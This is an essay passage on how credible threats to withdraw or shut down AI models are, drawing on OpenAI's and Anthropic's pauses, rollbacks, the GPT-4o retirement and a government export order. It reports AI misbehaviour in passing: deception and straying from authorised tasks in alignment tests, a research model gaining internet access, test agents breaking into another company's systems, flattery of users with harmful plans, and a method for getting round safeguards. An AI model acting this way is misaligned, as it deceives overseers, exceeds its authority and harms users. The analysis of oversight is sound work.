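Taylor's figure is limited evidence about threats. Boards sometimes let a failing chief executive announce her own retirement, and if the data count such departures as voluntary, the true dismissal rate is higher and the implied cost of dismissal lower. His model is also about learning who is able, so it doesn't measure how much the fear of dismissal improves conduct. He adds that some entrenchment may be worthwhile at the time of hiring, since a friendly board can help attract a talented candidate. That argument is weaker for an AI, which doesn't have to be persuaded to take the job, although its developer may want some assurance before building it.

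### Holding back a model

AI companies have refused to release some models and withdrawn others already in use. Only a withdrawal tests the threat to shut down a model in use, because customers can't depend on a model they have never had. A company can credibly threaten to reject a model before release even if it would never shut one down once it was in use.

In September 2026 OpenAI shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to release in October. Saachi Jain, who leads the company's safety work, said the model fell short of OpenAI's standards in alignment tests, which check whether a model keeps to its developer's intentions. Reuters reported on September 28 that the Wall Street Journal had described more deception and trouble staying within authorised tasks. OpenAI lost some weeks of sales and had to explain the delay, but no customer had to give anything up. It never reversed the decision,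 and released a later model, GPT-6.2 Astra, in mid-November.

That month OpenAI also paused training and evaluation of its most capable models, from September 20 to October 1. The company explains in *Managing frontier AI risk* (November 2026) that it did so because a research model had gained limited access to the internet. The pause delayed research by eleven days, and training now runs without live internet access. In August OpenAI had announced a two-week pause of some reinforcement learning, a form of training that rewards a model for good results.

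In these cases, OpenAI itself decided to stop because of something a model had done. That is more than the theory of empty threats predicts for a company under commercial pressure. But each stop was short or a successor soon followed. OpenAI also reports that it can now halt a training job's output within 35 seconds of an order, which makes stopping easier for its engineers but not for a customer whose payments department runs on the model.

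Governments have held models back too. In the summer of 2026, OpenAI limited the initial release of GPT-5.6 at the US government's request. A Lawfare analysis that October argued that such requests, together with the export order against Anthropic, amounted to a licensing system, although the executive order behind the government's voluntary testing scheme disclaims any licensing requirement.

### Taking a model away from its users

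The clearest case of a company removing a released AI for its conduct is a minor one. On April 25, 2025, OpenAI updated GPT-4o, then the standard model in ChatGPT. The new version flattered users and agreed with them too readily, sometimes when they described harmful plans. Three days later, OpenAI began restoring the previous version. It later said that its measurements before release had looked good, though some expert testers had felt that something was slightly off.

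OpenAI lost almost nothing by withdrawing the update, because it went back to a version that people had been using happily the week before, and most users didn't have to change anything. If a firm keeps the last good version of its agent ready to run, its exit value can be close to what it gets from the agent itself, at least for faults introduced by an update. Going back doesn't solve the problem if the older version has the same hidden character.

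Withdrawing GPT-4o altogether was much harder. On August 7, 2025, OpenAI introduced GPT-5 and removed GPT-4o and several other models from ChatGPT's menu. It did this to spare users from choosing between models, not to punish GPT-4o. Many users protested that they preferred the old model's warmth or had built their work around it, and some described losing it as losing a friend. Within days, OpenAI restored it for paying subscribers. Sam Altman, the chief executive, admitted that the company had underestimated how much people valued some of GPT-4o's qualities, and promised plenty of notice before any future removal.

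The replacement scored better on most tests, so anyone judging by performance alone would have expected almost no difficulty in switching. The difficulty came from habit and affection, and OpenAI discovered it only when it tried to switch. Like the staff's fondness for the firm's agent, this affection would protect an untrustworthy AI just as well as a trustworthy one.

Retiring GPT-4o later became easier. In January 2026 OpenAI announced that it would remove the model from ChatGPT on February 13, and this time it kept to the plan despite further protests. The company said that only 0.1% of users still chose GPT-4o each day, and that it had added warmer styles and more ways to adjust the personality of newer models. Families had by then sued OpenAI over deaths that they blamed partly on ChatGPT, but OpenAI gave low use as its reason. So dependence on a model doesn't always grow with time.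 A company can reduce it by building a replacement for what users would miss and letting them switch before it withdraws the old model.

Shutting down a model is easier for a decider that doesn't bear the loss. On June 12, 2026, the US Commerce Department issued an export order that made Anthropic withdraw its two most capable models, which returned on July 1. Anthropic lost nearly three weeks of business from its best products, and its customers had to use weaker models or go elsewhere. The Commerce Department lost no revenue, so it found it easier to stop the models than Anthropic would have.

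The stated concern was that people could use a particular method to get around the models' safeguards, so a model could have helped to avoid the order only by resisting that method. Outsiders can't tell what settled the matter, because the government didn't publish the order, and the two explanations below lead to opposite predictions about the next case. If Anthropic had repaired the safeguards, the models' return shows that the threat got results. If officials gave way because customers or allies complained, the return shows that even a government finds a long shutdown hard to sustain.

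A handful of withdrawals by two companies can't show how often overseers follow through. The motives were also mixed. OpenAI's pause in September came two months after agents it was testing had broken into another company's systems, so safety, fear of lawsuits and its public image were all reasons to stop. And the public cases leave out any overseer who found a breach and quietly carried on, as the theory predicts a dependent firm would.

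Export controls, lawsuits and angry subscribers put pressure on companies, but none of these decisions carried out a threat made to an AI. Such pressure can still change how AIs behave, because a company that fears losing a product may train the next one more carefully. This effect doesn't depend on the model having any information about shutdown, because the pressure changes the developer's payoffs instead of the agent's. Later models may also be trained on news of past withdrawals. So far, that record shows OpenAI reversing a bad update in days and a popular model returning just as fast.

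### A promise to pause, and its revision

AI companies have also promised to pause development or withdraw models under certain conditions. In September 2023, the first version of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy*, its voluntary rules for dangerous AI abilities, committed the company to stop training more powerful models, or delay their release, if its models' abilities outran the safety measures the policy required. Later versions also committed it to withdraw a released model and offer a less capable one in its place if it couldn't make the model safe enough, even with temporary measures.

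Those later versions already allowed Anthropic to relax its own requirements if a rival was about to reach the same dangerous abilities without equivalent protection, on the grounds that Anthropic would then be adding little to the total risk. It promised that if it did so, it would admit this publicly and press the US government for regulation.

Version 3.0, which took effect on February 24, 2026, dropped the general promise to pause. The policy now separates what Anthropic will do on its own from what it thinks the whole industry should do, and many of the strictest safeguards are in the second group. In exchange, Anthropic promised to publish safety goals and regular reports on the risks from its models, some with outside review. Time magazine reported that the company would still delay development, but only if it believed both that it was leading the race and that the risk of catastrophe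 was significant.

Anthropic's main reason was that the world may become less safe if a careful developer stops while others continue. The least careful companies would then set the pace of development, and the developer that stopped could no longer do useful safety research. Anthropic added that tests had often failed to show clearly whether a model had crossed one of the policy's danger thresholds. Some of the strongest safeguards also needed help from governments, which had done less than Anthropic hoped when it wrote the first version of the policy.

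Chris Painter of METR, which evaluates AI models, saw merit in the new reports. But he told Time that without fixed lines, danger might build up gradually, with no single moment that forced anyone to stop. Other critics argued that a promise to pause is needed most when rivals are pressing ahead, so a company that drops its promise for that reason was never bound by it.

Both sides can be right about the incentives. Suppose that continuing with a dangerous model is worth −6 to a company, pausing together with its rivals is worth −2, and pausing alone is worth −7, because the rivals would take its customers and build something equally dangerous anyway. The company's promise to pause alone is then not credible, as the critics suspected. It can credibly promise to pause if the others do, which supports Anthropic's case for rules that cover everyone, but each company would need a way to check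 that the others had stopped.

With these numbers, a penalty of just over 1 for continuing would also have made the lone pause credible. Anthropic could have tried to create such a penalty, for example by signing a contract to pay somebody else a large sum if it broke its word. The policy was voluntary and the company could amend it, so revising the promise brought only public criticism.
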